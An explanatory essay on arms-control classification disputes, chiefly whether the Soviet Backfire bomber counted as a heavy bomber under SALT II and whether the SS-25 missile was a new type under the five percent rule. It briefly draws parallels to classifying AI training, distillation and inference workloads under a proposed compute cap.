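# Disputes over whether weapons fell inside arms treaty categories, and what they teach about classifying AI workloads under a compute cap

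## Treaty categories and how disputes about them arise

Since the late 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have signed a series of arms control treaties on missiles, bombers and weapons in space. For each one, negotiators first had to settle which machines it covered. A treaty category is a class of weapons or activities that an agreement defines and then limits or bans, such as "intercontinental ballistic missile" or "heavy bomber". States have often disagreed about whether a known weapon belonged to such a category. These classification disputes held up negotiations for years, and one was part of an American president's reason for abandoning a treaty. A cap on the computation used for artificial intelligence (AI) would also need categories, and similar disputes could arise over them.

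### Why a limit needs a definition

A ceiling on weapons means little unless both sides know what counts toward it. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), also called the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty or SALT II, set a ceiling of 2,400 on the combined total of launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, launchers for submarine-based missiles, heavy bombers, and ballistic missiles carried by aircraft. Each side could choose its own mix of the four, so classifying an aircraft as a heavy bomber left room for one fewer missile launcher. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), one of the two fundamental disagreements in the talks was whether a new Soviet bomber, the Backfire, belonged under that ceiling.

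A weapon's category can also determine how much it counts toward a treaty limit. START I capped each side at 6,000 warheads, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I)* (2022) gives the counting rules for bombers. A bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as one warhead. Each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for those missiles counted as ten, and each of the first 180 Soviet ones counted as eight. Moving fifty American bombers from one category to the other would therefore have changed the American total by 450 warheads, even if the United States built and scrapped nothing.

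Because so much depends on how a weapon is labeled, each government has a reason to read a definition narrowly for its own weapons and broadly for the other side's. Designers can also build weapons right up to a definition's limits. Negotiators have responded by defining more and more terms. The State Department's *START Treaty Definitions Annex* covers more than 120, including "each year" (twelve months from the treaty's entry into force or an anniversary of it) and "produce" (which includes making just one). Most of this detail prevents an argument that somebody could otherwise have started.

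### The agreements and their status

The Outer Space Treaty, signed in 1967 and still in force, bans states from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth.

The first round of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements, both dated 26 May 1972 and no longer in force. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against missiles. *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* describes the Interim Agreement as taking the first steps to check the rivalry in land- and submarine-based offensive weapons.

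Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, and neither country ratified the treaty. Both governments still promised to keep to its terms as long as the other did. *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* recounts that this political commitment lasted until May 1986, when Ronald Reagan ended it for the United States.

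The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A cruise missile is an unmanned, guided weapon that flies on aerodynamic lift for most of its path. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it.

START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, dates from 1991, entered into force in 1994 and expired in 2009. Its successor, New START, took effect in February 2011 and expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia with no legally binding limits on their deployed strategic weapons. The United States had not answered a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's central limits informally, as Liang reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026).

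The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) describes the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) as an informal association. Seven governments announced it on 16 April 1987, and it now has 35 members, which coordinate their controls on exports of missiles and missile technology. The MTCR is not a treaty and is not legally binding, but its members still need categories because they apply their greatest restraint to systems that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres.

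### The measurements behind the categories

A ballistic missile fires its engines early in flight and then coasts along an arc. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is land-based and has a range of more than 5,500 kilometres. SALT II bases this threshold on the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union.

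Range is the total distance a weapon can fly. Radius, which matters for aircraft, is how far one can go and still return, so without refuelling it is at most half the range. A bomber may therefore be able to reach another continent but not fly there and back without refuelling. The State Department annex defines range differently for three kinds of weapon. For an air-launched cruise missile, it is the distance flown until the fuel runs out. For a ballistic missile, it is the distance from the launch point to the point where a warhead lands. For an aircraft, it is the distance flown without refuelling, on full tanks, with 7,500 kilograms of weapons aboard. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) uses another definition, based on the trajectory that carries a rocket farthest in still air. It disregards any operational restriction, so a government's promise to fly a missile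 only 250 kilometres does not change the missile's range under that definition.

Throw-weight is the combined weight of a ballistic missile's reentry vehicles (the shells that bring the warheads back through the atmosphere), the devices that release and aim them, and its decoys. Payload is a looser term. In the MTCR annex, it means all the mass that a rocket or drone carries or delivers and that it does not need to stay in flight. In START I, it refers to what separates from a particular rocket stage, so payload figures under the two agreements may not match.

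American officials worried about the large throw-weight of Soviet missiles, because a missile that can lift more can carry more warheads or bigger ones. They wanted a separate category for heavy ICBMs, but the two sides took years to agree on what "heavy" meant. An American paper of November 1975, attached to the *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975), still listed the definition as unresolved three and a half years after SALT I. The SALT II negotiators eventually defined a heavy ICBM as one with a greater launch-weight or throw-weight than the heaviest light ICBM either side had deployed by the date of signature. That definition works only if both sides already agree which missiles are light. The START I negotiators instead used fixed limits, classifying an ICBM as heavy if it had a launch-weight above 106,000 kilograms or a throw-weight above 4,350 kilograms.

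A type is a weapon design, and a treaty classifies all examples of it together. SALT II allowed each side one new type of light ICBM. A missile counted as new if it differed from the missiles already flight-tested by more than five percent in length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight, or if it had a different number of stages or kind of propellant. The Soviet SS-25 missile later led to a dispute over the five percent limit.

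SALT II gave neither country the right to send inspectors to the other, so both relied on national technical means (their own satellites, radars and signal interception). This probably explains why the treaty limits missile launchers and not the missiles themselves. A satellite can find and count silos, but a missile in a shed is much harder to find. START I added on-site inspections.

### Four kinds of classification dispute

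Classification disputes differ in what it would take to end them.

Some disputes are about facts. Both sides accept the definition but disagree about what the weapon can do. Washington and Moscow agreed that the INF Treaty's lower range limit was 500 kilometres, but disagreed about how far a certain Russian cruise missile could fly. Good enough data would settle a dispute like that, but it may arrive late or never. The START I negotiators planned for such delays, so under the State Department's *START Treaty Throw-Weight Protocol*, if the parties disputed a missile's throw-weight, the value in the official notification stood until their joint commission resolved the matter.

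Other disputes are about what a treaty's words mean, and they can arise even when both sides know exactly how a weapon works. In the 1960s the Soviet Union developed a missile that sent its warhead along an orbital path and brought it down before it completed one orbit. Whether that counts as placing a weapon in orbit depends on the meaning of "placing", which can't be settled with radar tracks. The SALT II negotiators removed the doubt for their own treaty by naming "fractional orbital missiles" in the ban.

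Disputes over omission concern weapons that negotiators left out on purpose. Early in the SALT II talks, the Soviet side proposed including American forward-based systems, meaning shorter-range nuclear-capable aircraft stationed within reach of Soviet territory, but the final ceilings do not cover them. A government can resent such a gap for years, but it is objecting to the agreement itself, and only a new agreement can change that. Putting an exclusion in writing leaves very little to argue about later. SALT II, for example, states that 177 disused American launchers for Atlas and Titan I missiles fall outside its limits.

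Disputes over attribution arise when items look the same from outside but only some of them belong in the category. SALT II put a lower ceiling on launchers of missiles with several warheads that can each strike a separate target. Soviet silos around Derazhnya and Pervomaysk looked alike whether the missile inside had one warhead or several. The negotiators settled the dispute by counting every silo in both areas against the lower ceiling.

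Real cases mix these kinds of dispute. The argument over the Backfire was partly about how far the aircraft could fly and partly about whether its range or its intended mission should determine its classification, and a government with a weak case on one point can shift to the other. In *The INF Treaty and New START* (2026), Mark Schneider of the National Institute for Public Policy, a severe critic of Russia's record, reserves "violation" for acts that a treaty specifically prohibits and uses "circumvention" for weapons that reach a banned capability through loopholes. The distinction is useful even to readers who doubt Schneider's verdicts. Loopholes are usually omissions or terms whose meaning is disputed.

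Concealment differs from all four. In a classification dispute, a state openly says that its weapon falls outside the category, whereas a state that hides a weapon hopes the question never comes up, and the weapon may clearly belong to the category. SALT II handles the two separately. Article II contains the definitions, and Article XV bans deliberate concealment that impedes verification by national technical means. The ban covers encrypting telemetry, the data a missile radios back during a test flight, when the encryption impedes verification.

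Political argument tends to mix classification disputes with other complaints about a treaty partner's conduct. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022) lists Reagan's reasons for dropping SALT II in 1986: that the Soviet Union had deployed a second new type of ICBM, the SS-25, that it had too many delivery vehicles, and that it encrypted telemetry. Only the complaint about the SS-25 was a classification dispute. The encryption made that dispute harder to resolve, however, because analysts used telemetry to estimate throw-weight, one of the properties that determined whether a missile was new.

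### The same problem in computing

A compute cap would be an agreed limit on the computation used for specified AI work. Its advocates would prefer to ban dangerous AI directly, but, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concedes, people understand the dangers too poorly to write such a ban, so the proposals target large training runs as a proxy. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. A workload is any job run on AI chips, and its size is measured in total FLOP. The draft agreements that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares would prohibit training above totals that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Training sets a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, by exposing it to large amounts of data. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually with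 much less computation than the first training run. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a cheap way for models to gain more powerful capabilities. Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs. Each answer takes little computation, but a service with hundreds of millions of users can use vastly more in total than the training did, according to *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026). All four kinds of dispute can arise here. Parties to a cap could disagree about a question of fact, such as how many FLOP a run used, or a question of meaning, such as whether "training" covers distillation. If the negotiators had left inference out on purpose, a party could come to resent the omission. Attribution would be a problem where training and inference run on identical chips, because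 inspectors would have to determine which workloads count against the cap.

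## Mission or capability: the Backfire bomber

The Tu-22M, which NATO called the Backfire, is a swing-wing Soviet bomber that an American satellite first photographed in August 1969. From early 1975 until June 1979, American and Soviet negotiators argued over whether it was a heavy bomber that belonged under the SALT II ceiling. In *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, Croker (1980) ranked the dispute among the longest and most rancorous of the talks, but not among the major issues. Croker, a US Air Force colonel writing at a State Department seminar, favoured ratifying the treaty even though the Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted the aircraft counted.

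### A definition with a blank in it

Article II of the SALT II treaty counted four categories of aircraft as heavy bombers. The first was a list of current types: the American B-52 and B-1, and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev, which NATO called the Bear and the Bison. The second was any future type that could carry out a heavy bomber's mission in a manner "similar or superior" to the listed types. The third was any type equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres, and the fourth was any type equipped for air-launched ballistic missiles.

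The Backfire was not on the list of bombers that "currently" counted, and it was not a future type in any ordinary sense, since Soviet units had been flying it since 1974. A lawyer could have argued that the parties agreed to exclude it when they left it off the list, or that the clause on types "in the future" would still cover it if Soviet engineers improved it enough.

The future clause was ambiguous because "can" refers to what an aircraft is able to do and "mission" to what an air force uses it for, and the two readings led to different classifications of the Backfire. The negotiators signed the definition without saying what the mission of a heavy bomber was, and left the criteria to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that dealt with questions about the treaty. They had tried to define "heavy bomber" earlier, but by May 1975 debate in a working group on definitions had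 become so acrimonious that the head of the American delegation, Ambassador U. Alexis Johnson, ordered his people to stop trying.

The cruise missile clause could have covered the Backfire regardless of its mission, but only if Soviet engineers had fitted it for missiles with a range of more than 600 kilometres. The missiles it usually carried had an operational range of about 150 nautical miles (280 kilometres).

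Negotiators excluded the Tupolev-142, a submarine hunter related to the Bear, in writing by adding an agreed statement that it was a different type from the listed bombers. They dealt with the Backfire instead in a side statement, an assurance given alongside a treaty but not written into its articles.

### How far it could fly

American analysts could not look up how much fuel a Backfire held, so they estimated it from photographs. By the mid-1970s, American satellites could resolve details smaller than 30 centimetres. Analysts measured the fuselage and checked it against aircraft of known size, such as the Bear. They estimated the internal volume from the outside dimensions, then the fuel capacity from that volume. To estimate range from fuel capacity, they also had to assume an engine efficiency and a flight profile (the heights and speeds at which the crew would fly).

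The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy* draws on declassified CIA memos to show how heavily the estimates depended on those assumptions. North American Rockwell, General Dynamics, the Royal Air Force and the US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division had all produced high estimates. When the CIA's estimate came out much lower in 1976, Major General George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, asked why it alone disagreed. The CIA office in charge answered that the earlier studies agreed because they all assumed that fuel filled most of the available space, that the engines performed like uprated airliner engines, and that the aerodynamics of takeoff and cruise were ideal. Newer intelligence had undercut these assumptions.

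Bill Sweetman and Doug Richardson, two journalists at the magazine *Flight International*, got a similar answer from public material. They traced a grainy 1977 photograph of a Backfire in flight and drew up plans from it. They reasoned that the thin outer wings could not hold much fuel, and that the tanks could not run all the way forward to the cockpit, because nearly all the fuel would then lie ahead of the centre of gravity and the aircraft would go badly out of balance as the fuel burned. They estimated the fuel load at 50 tonnes. In 1992 Sweetman read in a fact sheet from Tupolev, the bomber's designer, that the figure was 54 tonnes. A technical table in circulation at the time of the estimate, which Croker reproduced, lists about 68 tonnes, a quarter too high.

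Each side accused the other of manipulating the range estimates. *Reckless Concession*, a newspaper column from George Bush's time as CIA director, called the low estimate "politically convenient" for an administration looking to rationalise a concession. An engineer at McDonnell Douglas, which had done the CIA's analysis, told Sweetman that Keegan had threatened the firm's F-15 contract unless it changed its figures, though that story is second-hand. A naval intelligence officer who reviewed the dispute in August 1976 was probably fairest to both sides in finding that the evidence was inconclusive and that the answers depended largely on "the assumptions with which one starts". The range that became known after the Cold War is near the low end of the CIA's estimates.

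| Estimate | Range (nautical miles) | Range (km) | Half the range (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA and State Department, 1976 | 3,525–4,150 | 6,528–7,686 | 3,264–3,843 |
| US Air Force, 1976 | 5,400 | 10,001 | 5,000 |
| Known after the Cold War | 3,700 | about 6,800 | about 3,400 |
| Soviet figure, January 1976 | about 2,400–2,600 | 4,400–4,800 | 2,200–2,400 (given as a radius) |

The last column matters because people on all sides confused range with radius. The Soviet figure was a "maximum operational" radius, so it looks like a third of the American estimates but must be doubled to compare it with them. Even doubled it is low, though an operational radius normally allows for fuel reserves and for flying low or fast near the target. The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* (1978), a paper by a critic of the negotiations, shows the confusion. Its map of the North Atlantic uses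 an unrefuelled "range" of 2,650 nautical miles, which is about half the Air Force's range and almost certainly a radius. Its technical table gives a combat radius of 6,000 kilometres, which would mean a range of 12,000, well beyond even the Air Force's estimate.

SALT II had no range threshold for bombers, but its ICBM threshold of 5,500 kilometres, the distance between the two mainlands, is a rough yardstick. Every American estimate in the table exceeds that distance, and none reaches the 11,000 kilometres needed for a round trip. The dispute between the CIA and the Air Force over the Backfire's range therefore could not settle whether it was an intercontinental bomber, because that depended on whether a one-way trip counted. The dispute did affect estimates of how much of the United States the aircraft could reach. On the CIA's lowest figure, it could fly about 1,000 kilometres past the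 nearest US border, and on the Air Force's, about 4,500. Both figures overstate its reach, since no real mission starts at the Soviet border.

### One-way trips, tankers and altitude

A Backfire crew on a one-way mission could land in a third country such as Cuba, so the flight need not have been suicidal. Donald Rumsfeld, as Secretary of Defense, maintained that Backfires could cover virtually all of the United States this way without refuelling or Arctic bases. His claim seems to depend on the Air Force's estimate of the bomber's range. American practice made such flights plausible. According to the Heritage Foundation, B-52 crews planned to land in places like Turkey or Iran after striking the Soviet Union, and nobody doubted that the B-52 was a heavy bomber.

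Aerial refuelling would have changed the answer far more than any correction to the fuel-tank estimates. Every Backfire seen up to 1976 had a refuelling probe, and a joint American intelligence estimate that December concluded that refuelling would considerably increase the bomber's intercontinental reach, even if the lowest estimate of its range was right. But the Soviet Union was short of tankers. SALT II records thirty-one Myasishchev bombers converted to tankers. The Heritage Foundation put the number at 45 to 50 and warned that a new tanker based on the Il-76 transport was on the way, but CIA analysts saw no tanker build-up to match the Backfire force. American negotiators could not press the point, because their own bombers relied heavily on refuelling and they wanted to keep the American tanker fleet out of the talks. The data they used for their case therefore left refuelling out.

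All the high estimates of the Backfire's range also assume a subsonic cruise at high altitude, where a jet flies farthest on its fuel. The bomber's shape suggested that its designers had cared more about supersonic dashes and low flight through heavy defences, both of which burn fuel quickly. In the Heritage Foundation's table, flying the middle part of the mission low cuts the combat radius from 6,000 kilometres to 4,250. Both figures are too high, but the drop gives some idea of how much range is lost by flying low. To reach America, a Backfire crew would have had to fly high and slow, where radar could detect them most easily. American air defences were thin by the 1970s, so being detected mattered less than it might have.

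### Two ways to classify the same aircraft

American military leaders argued for counting the Backfire on the principle that arms control should judge any weapon by what it can do, because intentions can change. They also pointed out that the Backfire had at least marginal intercontinental range without refuelling, which no agency in Washington disputed. General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that its capabilities were "similar or superior" to those of aircraft that both sides accepted as heavy bombers. The obvious comparison was the Bison, and if that counted, it was hard to see why a newer and faster aircraft with a similar payload should not. A panel of the House Armed Services Committee estimated that 400 Backfires would add 25 to 30 percent to the explosive power that Soviet forces could deliver.

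Officials on the other side, mainly in the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, did not accept that capability should decide. They thought a marginal ability to reach America did not show that the Backfire was built for that purpose. Its actual use suggested a different one, since Soviet commanders divided the aircraft almost equally between long-range aviation and the navy and based them for attacks on Europe and on shipping. The CIA, which had no vote on policy, agreed about the role. The December 1976 estimate added that if Moscow ever meant to send large numbers of Backfires against the United States, it would almost certainly upgrade them or build compatible tankers first. Moscow had little reason to plan such attacks, because so many of its missiles were already aimed at the same targets. The Pentagon's own SALT task force thought the Backfire was the best in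 the world if classed as a medium bomber and the worst if classed as a heavy one.

The evidence about role has held up. As more Backfires entered service, satellite images kept showing them at bases suited to European and naval missions, and the tanker fleet stayed small. This does not refute the case for capability, because its supporters had mostly conceded the point. The Defense Intelligence Agency agreed in 1976 that peripheral and naval attack were the aircraft's current primary missions, but it worried that Moscow could change them at any time. I think the two sides really disagreed about warning time. A tanker fleet takes years to build and is visible in photographs, while moving squadrons to a northern airfield takes much less time. The observed role was therefore strong evidence against refuelled round trips but much weaker evidence against one-way flights.

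Neither government applied its preferred test consistently. Since 1969 Soviet negotiators had wanted "strategic" to cover any weapon that could strike the other side's homeland, wherever it was based. That definition would have included American forward-based systems. Their argument had merit, since a nuclear bomb does the same damage whether it comes from a nearby airfield or from North Dakota. But under the same definition, a Backfire able to reach New England was strategic too. The United States argued for classifying the Backfire by its capability but its own forward-based aircraft by their role.

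This symmetry strongly influenced the outcome. American officials expected that if they forced the Backfire under the ceiling, Moscow would insist on counting the forward-based aircraft, and the State Department judged that the United States would lose more than it gained. Moscow already had 200 to 250 weapons to destroy, and each Backfire counted would have added one more.

### From counting to promising

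Henry Kissinger, then Secretary of State, was at first willing to leave the Backfire out of the count. After Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on the ceiling at Vladivostok in November 1974, Kissinger told reporters that neither the Backfire nor the American FB-111 would count as a heavy bomber. Senator Henry Jackson, who had presidential ambitions, wanted about fifty Backfires included, and the Pentagon was unhappy too. The Soviet delegation presented a draft treaty in February 1975 that excluded the aircraft, but the American draft that followed in March included it.

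Kissinger went to Moscow in January 1976 with two offers. Under one, the 120 Backfires already built would stay outside the ceiling and all later ones would count as heavy bombers, so otherwise identical aircraft would have been classified by their date of manufacture. The Soviet side refused. The other offer avoided classifying the Backfire. In *Message From Secretary of State Kissinger*, he told the White House that he had suggested a separate five-year agreement in which the Soviet Union would deploy no more than 275 Backfires through 1982 and the United States no more than 25 surface ships with cruise missiles. He justified the pairing by saying that the Backfire's claimed 2,200 to 2,400 kilometres was close to the 2,500 proposed for the ships' missiles, although the Backfire's figure was a radius and the missiles' was a range.

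Brezhnev did not reject this out of hand, but he and his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, repeated that the Backfire was not strategic. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, "guaranteed" that the Politburo would never agree to count the bomber, because its backers had sold it to them as a peripheral attack system. Kissinger came home to objections from the Pentagon, the Soviets angrily rejected a revised American package, and Ford gave up on a treaty for the election year.

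Carter's administration soon settled for leaving the Backfire out and bargaining over assurances. In September 1977 Gromyko proposed a letter with the aircraft's specifications and some measures against intercontinental use. American officials drew up twelve assurances of their own, which Secretary of State Cyrus Vance reportedly found so ridiculous that he left them to a deputy. In April 1978 Vance asked for a constant production rate, a ban on forward basing and restrictions on training, and Gromyko rejected parts of the request. By early 1979 the two governments had a text but no agreed production figure. In the State Department's *U.S. Oral Message to the Soviet Leadership*, American officials asked Moscow to confirm that the "present rate" of production meant no more than 30 aircraft a year, and cited the coming Senate vote.

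Brezhnev handed Carter the statement in Vienna on 16 June 1979. In it, the Soviet side described the Backfire as a medium bomber and said it did not intend to make the aircraft capable of "operating at intercontinental distances". It promised not to increase the bomber's radius of action in a way that would let it strike American territory, and said it did not intend to give it that capability in any other way, "including by in-flight refueling". It also promised not to raise the production rate. When Carter asked whether the rate was thirty a year, Gromyko refused to answer. The argument continued into the next day, until Brezhnev gave in and said for the record that the rate was thirty a year.

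Many senators were unimpressed by the statement. Members of the Foreign Relations Committee noticed that the Soviet Union said it had no plan to give the aircraft a capability that American intelligence thought it already had, and that production Backfires had come with refuelling probes from the start. The contradiction is smaller if the statement refers to radius, as its wording suggests, because a Backfire could reach the United States one way and still lack the radius to strike and return. The committee nevertheless wanted to make ratification depend on explicit Soviet agreement that the statement was legally binding. It voted down an amendment that would have counted each Backfire as three-quarters of a strategic delivery vehicle and each FB-111 as half of one. Fractional counting suited an aircraft that was only partly a heavy bomber, but the Soviet Union was certain to refuse, and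 supporters of the treaty saw the amendment as a way to kill the treaty.

### How the promises held

Production was the easiest promise to check. For the CIA's *Backfire Production from 1969 to Mid-1983, USSR* (1983), photo-interpreters compared pictures taken each June and July of the factory, test centres and airfields. They counted 122 new Backfires between July 1979 and July 1983, or 30.5 a year, and did not believe that output had passed 31 in any year. This count does not support an entry in the Congressional Record that alleged 32 to 36 a year. During the ratification debate, Senator Carl Levin had wondered whether 31 or 32 aircraft a year would be cause for abandoning the treaty, and the CIA's later count fell close to those numbers.

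According to the same study, the factory built only 22 Backfires in the year up to the Vienna summit, down from 31 the year before, probably because it was retooling for a new model. Brezhnev promised in writing to keep production at the "present rate". Read strictly, that could have meant 22 a year. Carter was trying to pin the promise down, but the figure of 30 he fought for would then have loosened it.

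In the White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), Reagan found that the Soviet air force had acted inconsistently with the 1979 statement by temporarily sending Backfires to Arctic bases in 1983 and 1984. Naval Backfires had used the same bases since 1975. The finding relied on the promise about radius and was "based on the U.S. estimate of that radius of action", so the legal dispute depended on the old factual one. The legal argument was also weak, because moving an aircraft north changes which targets lie within its radius but does not increase the radius. The disclaimer about "any other manner" fits Arctic basing better, but it expressed only an intention, and the statement omitted the explicit ban on forward basing that Vance had requested.

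In the autumn of 1985, American agencies still needed a decision on whether to raise the Backfire in the joint commission, according to the CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985). Reagan ended American observance of SALT II the following year. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive 260* records that the administration then left SALT II questions out of the findings in its next compliance report. The dispute over the Arctic flights lapsed unresolved. The Pentagon kept calling the aircraft "intercontinental-capable" in *Soviet Military Power*, its public survey of Soviet forces.

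Moscow again addressed the Backfire in a side statement, this time to START I. The Space Review also notes a later Soviet commitment not to fit the aircraft with refuelling probes. This went further than the 1979 disclaimer because an observer can see whether an aircraft has a probe. The factory built just under 500 Backfires before production stopped in 1993, and probably fewer than sixty remain in Russian service.

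## Modified or new: the SS-25 missile

The SALT II negotiators wrote a test for land-based missiles that anyone with good enough measurements could apply, although they never defined the mission of a heavy bomber. The two governments still disputed the SS-25, a mobile ICBM with a single warhead, because they could not agree on the measurements. Russians call the missile the Topol, and it first flew successfully in February 1983.

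### The five percent rule

SALT II allowed each side only one new type of ICBM. A missile counted as new if it had a different number of stages or kind of propellant from the ICBMs that the parties had flight-tested by 1 May 1979, or if it differed from them by more than five percent in size or weight.

Engineers could vary the size and weight of the one permitted new type during early tests. After the twenty-fifth launch, or the last launch before deployment if that came sooner, every missile of that type had to stay within five percent of the values reached by then.

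The Carter administration had originally sought to ban nearly all modifications, including new guidance systems and reentry vehicles. According to the FAS Public Interest Report's *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984), the Pentagon disliked this as much as Moscow did, because it would have blocked American modernisation plans. The two delegations agreed on the substance of the five percent rule in 1978, partly because smaller changes would have been hard to detect by photography and remote monitoring. The figure therefore reflected what analysts could measure and had little to do with how much change makes a missile militarily different.

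The two sides also swapped positions on how many new types to allow. Washington first proposed none, then asked for one with several warheads so that it could build its MX missile. Moscow wanted one with a single warhead, then offered to accept none, but by then Washington was no longer interested. The compromise allowed each side one new missile of its choice. Ralph Earle, the last head of the American delegation, later told the Washington Post that the restriction was "only 'a gesture'" toward the limits on quality that Washington had wanted (*Two Sticking Points of SALT*, 1986).

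After the five percent rule was in place, the Soviet delegation suggested applying it only to growth, so that a modified missile could shrink by any amount. By February 1979 Moscow was asking for a 20 percent allowance for decreases. The State Department refused in an oral message that month. American officials argued that Soviet designers could then present a broad range of new missiles as modified versions of the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, and that five percent in either direction was enough for any genuine modernisation. The final text makes one exception, for a missile that was more than five percent lighter only because it carried fewer reentry vehicles or decoys, with less propellant to match.

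### An old missile as the baseline

In late October 1982 the Soviet Union began testing the SS-24, a ten-warhead missile, and notified Washington that this was its one new type. A little over three months later, it flew the SS-25 from the same test centre, Plesetsk. When American officials asked about the second missile, Moscow said the SS-25 was a permitted modernisation of the SS-13.

Few people had given the SS-13 much thought. Soviet engineers first tested it in 1965, had trouble with its guidance and its motor, and deployed only 60. But it had three stages and burned solid propellant, as the SS-25 did, so it matched the newer missile on the two points where the treaty allowed no variation. Moscow could pick it because the treaty let each side compare a modified missile with any ICBM tested before the cut-off date, however old or obscure. (The choice of baseline matters for modified AI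 models too.)

The FAS Public Interest Report, whose publisher supported the treaty, said Moscow had probably planned to use this loophole from the start. The timing fits that suspicion. FAS's *RT-2PM*, a technical page on the SS-25, dates Soviet approval of the missile's development to July 1977, before Soviet negotiators accepted the five percent rule. The page also traces the design to the SS-16 and SS-20, mobile missiles that came after the SS-13, so "modernised SS-13" looks like a label chosen for the treaty.

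However, the treaty's test did not depend on whether a missile was derived from an older one. A missile designed from scratch was lawful if its measurements were close enough to the SS-13's, while a true descendant of the SS-13 was unlawful if it was six percent longer. American negotiators could have closed the loophole by listing the missiles each side could modernise. They had done something similar with the SS-16, which the treaty bans by name, along with production of its third stage and reentry vehicle.

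Some American analysts thought Soviet officials could also have defended the SS-25 as an early variation on the SS-24, the permitted new type, because the limits on that type took full effect only at the twenty-fifth launch. Soviet officials never made this argument, and it would have helped them only for a while, since the two designs would have had to converge before deployment.

### How large the difference was

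By 1986 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had estimated that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50 percent greater than the SS-13's. According to FAS's technical page, the US government claimed it was twice as great. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied in June 1986 that the Americans had underestimated the old missile and overestimated the new one.

The same page gives the SS-25's throw-weight as 1,000 kilograms. To pass the five percent test, the SS-13's throw-weight had to be at least 1,000 ÷ 1.05, or about 952 kilograms. The American claim of a 50 percent difference implies about 667 kilograms for the SS-13, and the claim of a doubling implies 500. If the SS-25 figure is right, the Soviet position holds only if American analysts underestimated the SS-13's throw-weight by at least 30 percent.

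Akhromeyev's version needs a smaller mistake in each estimate, because errors in opposite directions multiply. If the Americans had overestimated the SS-25 by 20 percent and underestimated the SS-13 by 16 percent, a lawful difference of 5 percent would have looked like 50 percent. Errors of that size were conceivable. One circulating figure for the Backfire's fuel load was 25 percent too high, even though analysts' photographs of the Backfire were much better than their data on the SS-13.

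The United States had never obtained complete data on the SS-13's launch-weight or throw-weight, because the Soviet Union tested the missile in the 1960s, when American surveillance was weaker. The Soviet Union knew the figures but would not disclose them. After an interagency review in March 1983, Reagan conceded that it was difficult to get "hard and fast evidence" of a violation, and officials admitted that they knew too little about the SS-13 to accuse the Soviet Union directly.

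Washington became more certain of a violation as flight tests of the SS-25 continued. The president's January message to Congress (Reagan Library, 1984) lists the testing of a second new ICBM among seven matters of serious concern, and the administration called it a probable violation at the time. The following February, the administration dropped "probable" and wrote that the Soviet Union "has violated" the provision (Reagan Library, 1985). According to a press account by Gertz (1986), American officials based their view on more than 20 flight tests, which they said showed "a completely different missile". Those tests must have improved the estimate for the SS-25, but they could not add anything to the record on the SS-13. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords* reported that the Soviet news agency Tass still denied that a second new type existed.

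The evidence leans toward the American charge. A gap of 50 percent is ten times the tolerance, so the missile could still count as new even if the estimates were badly wrong. But the case was weaker than the word "violated" suggests, because the percentage depended on a number from the 1960s that nobody in Washington could check.

The dispute was also odd because a U.S. presidential panel, the Scowcroft Commission, had recommended a move to mobile missiles with one warhead, which are hard to destroy and threaten less in a first strike. The United States was developing its own, the Midgetman, which would have been a second new American type after the MX. Officials said this was not yet a violation because the Midgetman was far from its first flight test. By June 1986, when Reagan had just decided to exceed SALT II's limits, the Pentagon counted 72 deployed SS-25s.

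### Encrypted test data

Satellite photographs could help analysts estimate a missile's length and diameter, but throw-weight was harder to determine, and for that they relied on telemetry. A test missile typically sends readings on 40 to 60 radio channels, such as its acceleration, fuel consumption and warhead releases. An analyst who knows an engine's thrust and the missile's acceleration can calculate how much mass the engine is moving.

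Both countries encrypted some of this data. SALT II banned encryption only when it impeded verification, and the rule was vague partly because of American secrecy. The Washington Post reported that for several years American negotiators could not mention telemetry, for fear of revealing what the United States could intercept, until a Soviet negotiator used the word first. The CIA pressed for a complete ban, while other officials wanted a looser rule. The United States never proposed a complete ban, mainly because its negotiators expected the Soviet Union to refuse.

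Soviet engineers heavily encrypted the telemetry from two SS-18 tests, in July and December 1978, and for the first time encoded information that would have helped the Americans determine throw-weight. Secretary of State Vance gave Ambassador Dobrynin a note saying that encryption like that used in those two tests would breach the treaty. Dobrynin accepted the note, but Moscow would not say directly that it agreed. The staff report that accompanied the treaty acknowledged that the parties had no criteria for deciding when missing telemetry impeded verification.

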